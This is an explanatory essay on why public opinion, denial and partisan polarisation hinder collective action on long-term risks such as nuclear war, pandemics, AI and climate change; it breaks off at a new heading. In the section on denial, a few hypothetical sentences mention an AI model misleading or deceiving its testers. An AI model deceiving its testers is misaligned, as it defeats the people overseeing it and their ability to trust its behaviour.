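# Public opinion and polarisation as obstacles to collective action on long-term technological risks

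## What makes a long-term technological risk a problem of collective action?

A long-term technological risk is a possible large-scale harm from technology whose worst effects come late, have no precedent or have a low probability in any one year. Nuclear war is the oldest example. Engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are newer ones, and climate change, though gradual, raises many of the same political difficulties. No person, party or country can remove these dangers alone, so studying them soon involves political questions about who would have to act, what they would have to give up, and whether voters would let them.

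An old argument from economics gives reason to expect inaction even among people who know the facts, agree about the danger and get on well with each other. Many people who worry about long-term technological risks blame the public instead. They say voters don't believe the warnings, don't care, or are too divided to agree on anything. They may be right, but any case against public opinion has to start from the economic argument.

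### Why people who agree may still do nothing

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act to further it, contrary to what social scientists then commonly assumed. His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) uses the case of a farmer who would profit from a tariff on imported crops. If the tariff passes, he benefits whether or not he pays dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. So he keeps his money, the other farmers reason the same way, and nobody lobbies. In a collective action problem like this one, all would gain if all contributed, but each does better by leaving the cost to others. Olson insisted that the problem arises "even when there is unanimous agreement in a group about the common good".

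Olson identified two ways a group can still secure a shared benefit. It may be small enough for one member's share of the benefit to cover the cost of providing it, or it may have selective incentives, his term for rewards that go only to those who contribute and penalties that fall only on those who don't. Examples include penalties for not paying taxes and a union's power to keep non-members out of a job.

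Critics came to call Olson's claim the "zero contribution thesis", a label the political scientist Elinor Ostrom records in her work. The claim is too bleak as a description of people, since volunteers in laboratory versions of the problem usually give up part of their stake, though they tend to give less as the rounds go on. It has held up better as a warning about large groups with no one to enforce an agreement.

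Economists call the tariff a public good for the farmers because nobody can exclude a farmer from it and one farmer's benefit doesn't reduce what the others get. A global public good has these two properties on a world scale, so it reaches every country, whether or not that country helped to pay for it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) list a stable climate, the eradication of diseases and a low risk of world-scale war as examples, and ask whether safe AI is one too.

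### A measure that costs 100 and is worth 1,000

Suppose a safety measure costs 100 and produces a benefit of 1,000, spread evenly across the world's population. A country with 4% of that population, roughly the share of the United States, gains 40. If it pays the full cost, it has a net loss of 60. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will refuse to pay, even though the total benefit is ten times the cost.

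Olson put the condition in general form. Let F be one member's fraction of the group's gain, C the cost and V the value to the whole group. The member has reason to pay alone only if

F > C / V

In the example F is 0.04 and C / V is 0.10, so the measure fails.

If 25 such countries shared the spending, each could pay 4 and gain 40, a profit of 36. But suppose that safety rises in proportion to spending. Then each unit a country spends returns only 0.4 to itself, whatever the others do. If one country drops out, the other 24 still supply a total benefit of 960. The dropout's share is 38.4 and it pays nothing, so it does better than the 36 it would gain by contributing. If every government reasons this way, none contributes and all get zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Barrett (1999) warns that among states with no common authority over them, the best outcome may not hold.

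The example is simple, and three changes to it matter a good deal.

A large country may gain enough from a measure to pay for it alone. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, so by this arithmetic either would gain over 170 and should pay the 100 unaided. Olson described a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it helped explain why large countries bear so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. Even so, a country that pays will buy too little. It stops once a further unit of spending brings the world less than 1/F, because its own share of the benefit then no longer covers the cost. For the country with 4%, 1/F is 25, so it won't pay for anything that brings the world between one and 25 times its cost, including the tenfold measure above.

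Countries could also form a coalition. Three of the 4% countries together would gain 120 from paying 100, so they could go ahead without the other 22. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that members of such a subgroup are also tempted to shirk, and that the subgroup cannot punish outsiders by withdrawing without hurting itself.

The third is whether the measure works in part. If it fails without all 25 contributions, a country that withholds its 4 loses its own 40, so it has good reason to contribute. Treaty designers can sometimes bring governments closer to this position. *Earth stewardship*, a study of environmental policy and social norms, credits part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, to its threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. But needing everyone is also a weakness. The philosopher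 Nick Bostrom observes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that ending an arms race may require every state to join, since one defector could undo the work of all the rest.

Real dangers may fit the collective action model less well than the standard account implies. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of US spending on pandemic, nuclear and AI safety. They put its cost below $400 billion and assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and after ten years of discounting at 7%, the package is worth $646 billion to Americans alone. Because this exceeds the cost, the United States would not need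 a coalition to justify the package, though it would if the same reduction cost $1 trillion.

The conclusion depends on the 0.1 points, which is a judgement and not a measurement. The two writers consider it low and think 0.5 more reasonable; at 0.06 the package would no longer pay for itself. Still, if they are even roughly right, free-riding between states cannot be the whole reason for inaction, because the United States would benefit from acting alone.

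They explain that many people would benefit from a safer world, but very few have an interest in working for one, because a campaigner puts in the effort and gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians have little reason to take up the cause while few voters know about the danger. Olson's problem therefore arises among the citizens of each country as well as between governments, and public opinion matters most at the domestic level.

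### What delay and lack of precedent add

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, notes that future generations would bear the consequences of a catastrophe but cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Unlike farmers who want a tariff, they do not yet exist to notice whether a government acts in their interest. Bostrom argues that even a single world government, with no rivals to free-ride on it, would capture only the small part of the benefit of reducing the risk that goes to people now alive.

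This point is strong for extinction in the far future but weaker for a catastrophe in the next decade. Shulman and Thornley estimate that 79% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2033 would belong to people already alive in 2023. Their proposed package of measures passes a cost-benefit test even if only those people's interests are counted.

Delay causes other problems too. Prevention must be paid for now, but nobody sees it succeed, because a war that never happens leaves no evidence of who prevented it. Governments usually wait for a failure and then fix its cause, but they cannot do that if the first failure leaves no chance to fix anything afterwards.

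Presidential terms are short compared with the time over which these risks build up. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a former research centre at Oxford, noted that small yearly probabilities accumulate. Shulman and Thornley cite an aggregate of forecasts that puts the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. If that figure held steady, the chance would be about 1.5% over a four-year presidential term and about 17% over fifty years. A president who ignores the danger will therefore very probably leave office without such a war having happened. A president who takes it seriously also has to reckon with a difficulty that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises about AI, which is that safety cooperation takes years or decades and the next administration can abandon what this one negotiated.

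### From opinion to joint action

Between a private worry and a working treaty lie at least six steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. People have to believe that the danger exists. Fossil fuel companies spent decades paying for campaigns that cast doubt on global warming.
2. They have to be concerned about it. Bostrom quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on people who would never hurt a child, yet who hear of human extinction and answer that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive.
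3. The concern needs salience, which is the weight an issue has in people's attention and votes, as distinct from which side they take. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika all gave warning, Leigh's lecture recalls, and in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity. A plausible reading is that the alarm passed with each outbreak.
4. Parties have to take positions that leave room for a majority. In 2020 Republican and Democratic leaders in the United States sent their supporters opposite signals about masks.
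5. Legislators have to pass a law. The US House of Representatives approved a cap on greenhouse gas emissions in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212, and the Senate never voted on the bill.
6. Governments have to agree with each other and keep to it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set modest goals and left out the biggest polluters, and the Copenhagen talks of 2009 broke down, as Sekeris (2015), in *Tragedy of the Climate Commons*, recounts.

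The list simplifies real politics. Influence also runs in the other direction, since many voters take their beliefs from party leaders, and governments sometimes act on matters that hardly any voter follows. The list is useful mainly for avoiding the common mistake of treating public worry as evidence of how people will vote. A poll in which 70% of respondents say they worry about some technology bears on the first two steps, but it doesn't show that anyone will vote on the issue. To find that out, pollsters have to ask separately what respondents name, unprompted, as the country's most important problem, or whether a candidate's stand on the subject would change their vote.

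### What "polarised" can mean

Writers who say that a country is too polarised to act may have any of three conditions in mind.

Issue polarisation is the distance between the policy positions of opposing parties or their supporters. Researchers ask both sides the same question, often on a seven-point scale, and compare the average answers and how much the answers overlap. The gap can grow even if nobody changes their mind about the issue, because people may move to the party that already shares their view.

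Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever their policy views. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55, and researchers track the average gap over time. Some surveys instead ask whether respondents would mind a son or daughter marrying a supporter of the other party. *Polarization and the Psychology of Collectives* traces this hostility to conflict between groups, which strengthens loyalty within them, and argues that polarisation within nations makes global cooperation harder. This argument explains how the effect could arise but does not measure its size.

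Political scientists measure division among leaders in the United States by estimating each legislator's position from recorded votes. Elsewhere, they often code party manifestos. Votes are imperfect evidence because party leaders choose which bills reach the floor, and an issue that divides their own party may never come to a vote.

The three can occur separately. Supporters of two parties can want the same rule for AI companies and still loathe each other, and party leaders can fight over a question on which their voters hardly differ. Moderated discussion might reduce the hostility between supporters without changing the dispute between leaders.

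### Five rival diagnoses

The simplest explanation for inadequate joint action on these risks is public indifference. Few people know much about the dangers and fewer vote on them, so politicians give them little priority. If this explanation is right, policy should change once the public pays more attention.

A second group of observers blames the parties. They argue that the public may care a great deal about a danger, but once it becomes associated with one party, half the country treats a warning about it as an attack. If they are right, similar threats should meet a weaker response where political division is deeper. But not all division comes from party loyalty. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) expects any global plan for AI safety to meet disagreements rooted in people's values and in their views of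 the risk itself, whereas Olson's farmers all wanted the tariff.

Olson's own work supports a third diagnosis, the influence of organised interests. If an industry has two large firms, each gets about half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, whereas each of a million people sharing a benefit gets only a millionth. Firms that profit from a risky technology will therefore organise long before the people exposed to it do. The sign of this would be a popular, salient and not especially partisan measure that still fails in committee.

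Even a united country may not take precautions if it expects a rival to race ahead. A review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), found broad agreement in papers on the subject that competition undermines precautions. The main disagreement was about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Rivals that distrust each other can still cooperate in some areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement from an international meeting of scientists, compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete hard for orders but still share safety information because doing so gives neither much of an advantage.

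The last diagnosis, the opposite of the first, is that the public, or those who speak to it, may fear too much. Even Bostrom, who wants far more spent on prevention, warns that speculative alarm could serve as an excuse for military aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties, and could leave the world in more danger than before. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp make a similar criticism of the academic study of existential risk, which they judge to carry a high "response risk", the danger created by the reaction to a threat.

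More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the balance may differ between nuclear weapons and AI. But they call for different responses. A campaign to frighten voters makes sense if the problem is indifference, although it does little about a rival state and may deepen a partisan dispute, and someone worried about excessive fear would want to stop it.

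## Why do people ignore or deny dangers they have never experienced?

Many people who do nothing about a danger are well aware of it. In the 1980s two researchers at the University of New Hampshire found that 44% of their students put the chance of nuclear war before the year 2000 at 50% or higher, and that 88% did not expect, or did not want, to survive one. More than half the students took part in some social or political cause, but only 12% did anything about the arms race. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, recounts the survey and sees much the same pattern today.

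The popular word for this is "denial". Denial is real, but the word also makes it tempting to diagnose opponents instead of answering their arguments, so it needs some care.

### Three things a person can deny

The sociologist Stanley Cohen grew up in apartheid South Africa and wondered why people who read the same papers and walked the same streets didn't seem to see what he saw. Later, in Israel, he worked on a report about the torture of Palestinian detainees. Officials answered that it didn't happen, that what happened was not torture, and that it was justified anyway. *States of Denial* (Cohen, 2001) sorts such answers by what the speaker refuses to accept.

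Literal denial is the claim that something did not happen or is not true. In September 1945 the journalist Wilfred Burchett reported that people in Hiroshima were dying of a mysterious sickness weeks after the bomb. By his account, an American officer told him he had fallen for Japanese propaganda. An AI company's spokesman would be doing the same if he denied that its model had ever misled a tester when the company had recorded such a case in its own safety report.

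Interpretive denial accepts the facts but gives them a milder meaning, often by renaming them. Nuclear strategists call the destruction of cities "countervalue" targeting, and Cohen treats the arms race's war-game analogies as a whole language for avoiding thought about catastrophe. In AI, a developer might call a model's deception of its testers a "glitch", either as a euphemism or because the developer doubts that a program can deceive anyone.

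In what Cohen calls implicatory denial, people accept the facts and their meaning but not what follows from them. The New Hampshire students may be a nuclear example. For AI, critics point to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who in May 2023 signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and then went on building more capable systems. The usual defence is that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful developers to be in front. This could be a strategy or an excuse, depending largely on whether it is true.

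Cohen is more cautious than many people who borrow his terms. He says that a denial of any kind may be correct. For example, a government accused of a massacre may not have committed one, and a bystander who says he can do nothing may be right. Cohen also warns that silence is hard to interpret, since people can say nothing about things they care about intensely.

### Anders and Lifton

The philosopher Günther Anders thought that human abilities had grown at different speeds. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956, English translation 2025), he described a "Promethean gap", named after the Titan who gave humans fire. He argued that people can make hydrogen bombs without being able to adequately imagine the consequences, and can kill hundreds of thousands of people without being able to mourn them. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) sets out the other gaps Anders listed,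 including one between knowledge and conscience.

Anders thought a person might be able to picture and repent of one murder, but not 100,000. In a 1959 passage quoted on the blog Imperfect Notes, he concluded that "the wider the gap, the weaker the brake-mechanism". On this view, people feel less inner resistance to using a more destructive weapon.

In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders (1957) told readers to make "Atom" their first thought on waking. He also wrote, in lines that Aphelis reprints, that the people who control the bombs are as unable as everyone else to grasp what they could do. If he was right, the public cannot rely on those in charge to feel the danger on its behalf.

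The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and found that great trauma made people either open out or close down. He called the closing down "psychic numbing", which he defined in an interview with the radio station WYSU (2023) as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". Some survivors needed this numbing for a time because they could not yet speak about what had happened. Lifton then applied the idea to people who had been nowhere near the bomb. On Columbia University's web page *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he argues that Americans had done whatever they could to avoid feeling guilty about Hiroshima.

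The numbness Lifton described can lift, and in *Beyond psychic numbing* (1982) he saw hope in the public awareness that was then feeding the movement against nuclear arms. Anders was more pessimistic because he believed people's capacity for fear had been too small for the bomb from the start. Neither man measured numbness or fear. Lifton's step from survivors to the general public is a bold analogy, because someone who has never felt a horror has no feeling to shut down. Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, objects that if all humans share the failing equally, Anders's theory explains little about who owns a dangerous technology and profits from it.

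### What surveys and experiments support

Psychologists have since tested narrower versions of these ideas, the best known of which is availability, the habit of judging a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. On estimates from the 1990s that Rendall cites, an average American was about as likely to die from an asteroid impact as from a plane crash, because an impact, though far rarer, would kill vastly more people. Yet almost everyone finds the plane more frightening. Long periods without a disaster encourage the same mistake. NASA officials grew relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle as flights kept returning safely, until the loss of *Challenger* in 1986.

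Availability explains the neglect of asteroids better than the neglect of nuclear war. People who ignore a danger because no example comes to mind should think it unlikely, but people don't think nuclear war is unlikely. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50%, although some of them were surely thinking of terrorism. That is well above the 17% over fifty years implied by the forecast of US-Russian nuclear war in the previous section. The survey figures may be unreliable, since a pollster's question can itself produce anxiety. In one European survey that Rendall mentions, 80% agreed at least in part that nuclear war frightened them, while 39% agreed at least in part that they had never seriously worried about it.

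There is firmer evidence that people respond too weakly to the number of victims. In an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues in the 1990s, people compared two wars, one with eight times the deaths of the other, and rated the deadlier war only twice as large. Suppose that the felt size of a disaster grows as some power *a* of the number of deaths, N:

felt size = Nᵃ

Then 8ᵃ = 2, so *a* is 1/3. On that curve, a war with a thousand times the deaths would feel only ten times as large. One comparison is not enough to establish the whole curve, but it gives a rough estimate of Anders's gap.

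People also tend to neglect dangers that seem far in the future. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were problems now. That answer is not obviously irrational. Rendall points out that nuclear deterrence is a "front-loaded good": people enjoy its benefits now and leave most of the expected harm to their descendants. If the yearly chance of war is low, each generation may expect to benefit on balance, until one suffers the war. In that case people would neglect the danger even without any bias, because most of the expected harm would fall on others.

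People also tend to put off problems they see no way to solve. The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied a Norwegian town where nearly everyone expressed serious concern about climate change and took part in other causes, but did next to nothing about this one. She concluded that much of the passivity came from a sense of powerlessness. Surveys find that Americans and Russians would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together but doubt that it can happen, largely because they expect other countries to refuse. Fear of nuclear weapons does not clearly build support for giving them up, since Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack are more strongly in favour of keeping them.

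In *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed that people also doubt a problem because they dislike the solutions others propose. They gave Americans a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, and varied only the policy that accompanied it. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation in green technology. Democrats answered much the same way in both cases, probably because they objected to neither policy.

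Campbell and Kay found a similar effect on the other side. People who favoured gun control played down the problem of violent break-ins after reading that looser gun laws would help to solve it. Both results rely on what people told a researcher minutes after reading a text, so they show that the effect exists but not how much real-world doubt it explains. Solution aversion is also distinct from party loyalty and from industry-funded campaigns of doubt, though all three can push the same person in the same direction. If it carries over to AI, a campaigner who presents every warning as a case for government licensing will lose some listeners who might have accepted the warning by itself.

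### How bad would extinction be?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit into a survey question. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most respondents ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those respondents which step was larger, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% to 100%.

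People who simply count deaths will choose the step to 80%, while those who care more about the lost future should choose the step from 80% to 100%, because only that step rules out recovery. Parfit took the second view and expected most people to disagree.

He was right about them. Schubert and colleagues divided 1,251 British people among five versions of the question. Of the 257 who saw the plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those 213 thought the step to extinction was the larger one. Each of the other versions changed one thing. One replaced humans with zebras, another made people sterile instead of killing them, and a third reminded people to consider the long-term consequences. The last, a utopian version, promised that the survivors' descendants would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans,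 and gave the plain and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was larger, among those who gave the expected ranking.*

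All the increases over the plain version are statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans. The zebra result is the oddest, because more people saw something special in the loss of a species when it was zebras rather than humans. Schubert and colleagues infer that people feel strongly for human victims, so they focus mostly on the first 80% of deaths, and that people neglect the long term unless someone brings it up.

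The reminder is better evidence for neglect than the utopian version, which changes the facts of the case. A future without war or depression is worth more than an ordinary one, and people who say so may be giving a sensible answer to a different question. Even with the reminder, participants read in bold type what they should think about, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

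People who don't see extinction as uniquely bad are not necessarily mistaken, since philosophers disagree about whether people who will never exist can lose anything. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more reflection might change people's minds, and found that those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking more often saw extinction as uniquely bad. But this correlation does not show that reflection caused their view, and reflective people could still be wrong.

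The researchers also surveyed people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They found most of them through the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the plain version, 24 thought the step to extinction was larger. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people who worry professionally about extinction start from a moral premise that most of the public doesn't share, or at least doesn't think of unprompted.

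*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) used online samples in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024 to examine why people who think extinction is bad don't put preventing it first. Disbelief did not explain this, since the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% in each of two surveys and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%, though the two countries' answers did not differ significantly. General fatalism did not explain it either, since 92% of the Americans who were asked thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk.

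How much priority people gave to preventing human extinction depended heavily on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another American sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before it deserved first place, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%.

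Two attempts to change people's priorities failed. In one, half of the 1,000 American participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which was intended to show them how much more was at stake with the whole world. Their median threshold for making extinction the top priority was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. In the other, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Afterwards, their priorities were the same as a control group's, and their median estimate of the risk was lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

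Coleman and colleagues think it plausible that these priorities are relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt it. One control group, which had just read about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth, leaned towards preventing extinction (+0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3). Another, two months later, leaned towards everyday problems (−0.68 on the same scale). It seems more likely that many people had no settled ranking of the two.

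### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener has tried to explain why dangers that people have never experienced pose a distinct political problem. In the familiar "tragedy of the commons", people overuse a shared resource, such as a pasture or a fishery. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) notes that societies can escape this tragedy because they learn from experience and organise. Fishermen, for example, see their catch shrink year after year, whereas people get no such series of warnings before a rare global catastrophe.

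Wiener gives three reasons why such risks get too little attention: the lack of a remembered example, numbness to mass death, and what he calls "underdeterrence". Courts and voters normally restrain dangerous conduct by threatening to punish it afterwards, but a company cannot be made to pay damages for a disaster that destroys the courts or costs far more than the company owns.

Wiener therefore thinks the best reason to act in advance on a risk is that people can't learn to manage it by trial and error, not that it is uncertain. Many uncertain risks can safely be approached that way. The public tends to worry more than experts do about dangers people have experienced, but he expects it to worry less than experts about the rarest ones.

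Survey evidence only partly supports the idea that people ignore or deny dangers they have never experienced. Coleman and colleagues cite a panel of 80 specialists in extinction risk whose median estimate of that risk this century was 6%, almost the same as the American public's 5%. If ordinary people worry less than experts, it is because they think a 5% chance matters less. The public also seems to think nuclear war is more likely than many forecasters do. Wiener's claim that the rarest catastrophes are the most neglected is therefore a better description of what governments do than of what people believe.

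### Dread, and the cost of too much of it

Wiener does not conclude that more fear is always better. Precaution against one danger can create another (the standard example is nuclear power), and he warns that badly chosen measures could themselves be catastrophic.

From the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, and he summed up the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and college students both ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it 20th, below swimming and bicycles. The experts' ratings followed the number of deaths in a typical year, whereas lay ratings followed what Slovic called "dread", the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal, and unfair in who bears the risk. The more people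 dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

The same laypeople thought that nuclear power killed very few people in an average year, but they worried about the exceptional year, which an average leaves out. Slovic concluded that the public sometimes lacks information but has a richer idea of risk than experts do, and that each side has something to learn from the other.

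Critics of nuclear regulation say that this dread did great harm. They argue that frightened voters demanded ever stricter rules, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which caused no immediate deaths. In their view, builders then had to redesign reactors halfway through construction, costs soared, utilities cancelled their orders, and the country burned coal instead. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by replacing fossil fuels, so if the critics are right, the cancelled reactors could have saved many lives.

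Fear of nuclear power explains the deaths that followed reactor closures better than it explains the rise in American building costs. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that people heated their homes less as a result, and that at least 1,280 more of them died in cold weather over the next few years. In the United States, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced more than half of the increase in reactor building costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as the supervision of labour, and found that safety rules accounted for only part of the growing cost of containment buildings. Some of the soft costs may also come from regulation, so its total share of the increase is unclear. The rules that critics call excessive may also have contributed to the industry's good safety record.

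The same public could dread nuclear power and leave nuclear war off its list of urgent problems. One likely reason is that a reactor has a site, an owner and a licensing hearing, so neighbours who object can sometimes stop it, whereas they have no comparable way to stop another country's missiles. If so, people may direct strong fear at whatever they can block, even if it isn't the most dangerous thing. With AI, they might direct it at a local data centre.

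### When is doubt about AI catastrophe denial?

Cohen wrote about atrocities, most of which had already happened, so witnesses could have seen them and governments could have kept records. No one can have witnessed or recorded a future AI catastrophe, so doubting that one will happen is not literal denial. A person can literally deny a test result or an accident report, but rejecting a forecast means disagreeing with someone's judgement, which requires reasons, just as making the forecast does.

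Cohen also describes a "denial paradox": to call someone's "I didn't know" a denial, the accuser has to assume that the person did know. In disputes about AI, the accuser often assumes that the danger is real, which is the point in dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics study and debate the question for weeks. Most were experts or forecasters with strong records. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%, so the two groups had barely moved towards each other. The sceptics may have been badly wrong, but they had spent weeks considering the danger, so their disagreement was not a refusal to think about it.

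They also gave those answers before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. Anyone who still gives the same number, worried or not, has to explain why nothing since then should change it.

One sign that someone is refusing to accept a danger is that they demand proof they never demand for welcome news. Another is that they cannot name any result that would change their mind. Campbell and Kay's experiment suggests a third check, which is to change the proposed remedy while keeping the evidence the same and see whether the person's estimate of the danger changes. People who believe in the danger can also fail this test. Someone who already wanted to break up the big technology companies, for example, may overrate the case for AI catastrophe.

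Implicatory denial is the hardest form to judge, because most people accept that there is some risk. A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and ranks healthcare higher may be avoiding an unpleasant thought, or may reasonably believe that sick people have the stronger claim. Cohen distrusts such reasons when a person knows what should be done, has the means to do it and runs no risk by acting. Few voters meet those conditions on AI. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, Americans rated governments' ability to reduce the risk of extinction at 5.8 out of 7 and a typical citizen's at 3.0. A minister or the head of an AI company comes much closer to meeting Cohen's conditions, although either would point out that acting alone is risky.

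## How does a shared danger become a quarrel between parties?

The habits of mind in the previous section ought to affect Democrats and Republicans about equally, since numbness to large death tolls has no obvious politics. Yet Americans' views of climate change differ enormously by party. On Gallup's questions about global warming, the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 15 percentage points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021. In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked Americans which of 21 policies should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The parties differed most over protecting the environment (47 points) and climate change (46 points), about ten points more than over anything else. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* gathers these polls, and its author, the researcher Jeffrey Heninger, has written the fullest attempt to trace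 how the gap arose, a 2024 report called *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*

### From 73–0 to a party badge

In September 1970 the US Senate passed the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to none. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it and created the Environmental Protection Agency the same year. But Republicans in Congress had opposed environmental bills somewhat more often than Democrats for decades. In the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, Democratic voters in the mid-to-late 1970s were about 10 points more likely than Republican voters to say the country spent too little on the environment.

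That gap closed during the 1980s because support rose in both parties, but faster among Republicans. Ronald Reagan, president for most of the decade, wanted less regulation, and his administration cut a new federal centre for climate research. But he also championed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which the Senate approved unanimously, and his administration helped set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In 1992 the Senate approved the UN's framework convention on climate change without a roll-call vote.

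By then the environmental movement had begun to align with the Democratic Party. Al Gore, who had studied under the climate scientist Roger Revelle, led congressional hearings against Reagan's research cuts. After the drought and heat of summer 1988, environmental groups made global warming a main cause, partly because people who cared about forests, air pollution or energy conservation could all campaign on it. When Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, they won endorsements from the Sierra Club and other groups that had mostly stayed out of party contests.

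In 1993 the new Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It was an awkward climate policy because it exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit hardly any carbon dioxide. Industries asked for exemptions, and each one the administration granted encouraged others to ask. The House of Representatives passed the tax, but it could not get through the Senate, where David Boren, a Democrat from oil-producing Oklahoma, was among its leading opponents. Congress settled for a small tax on petrol. In 1994 the Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, and voting for the BTU tax hurt several members in that election. Gun control also helped the Republicans, as did the national campaign of Newt Gingrich, a former Sierra Club member who became Speaker.

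The next fight was over the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 the Senate resolved, 95 to 0, not to support a climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. In December Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue the negotiations, and the resulting treaty left out developing countries. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

Around the time Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, more Democrats became climate activists and more Republicans became sceptics, though the film did not change public opinion overall. A few Republicans, including Senator John McCain and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger of California, still wanted limits on emissions. In the General Social Survey, Democratic support for environmental spending stayed roughly steady across the 1990s and 2000s, while Republican support fell steeply.

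Heninger concludes that none of this was inevitable. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a short statement of his thesis, argues that environmentalists sought alliances with Democrats and neglected Republicans who were still receptive, and that badly designed bills then gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity. His account of what happened is much stronger than his claim that it could have gone differently. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, written in the style of a referee's report, found very little support for the idea that Republicans in the early 1990s could have been won over, and none for the idea that environmentalists courted only one side. It also raises the question of why Gore's opposition to Reagan in the 1980s didn't divide the public at the time.

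These objections seem right. Reagan's record and Gingrich's past membership in an environmental group show that some Republicans were open to environmentalism when it cost their supporters little, but not that they would have remained open to it once the proposals affected coal and oil.

### Taking cues

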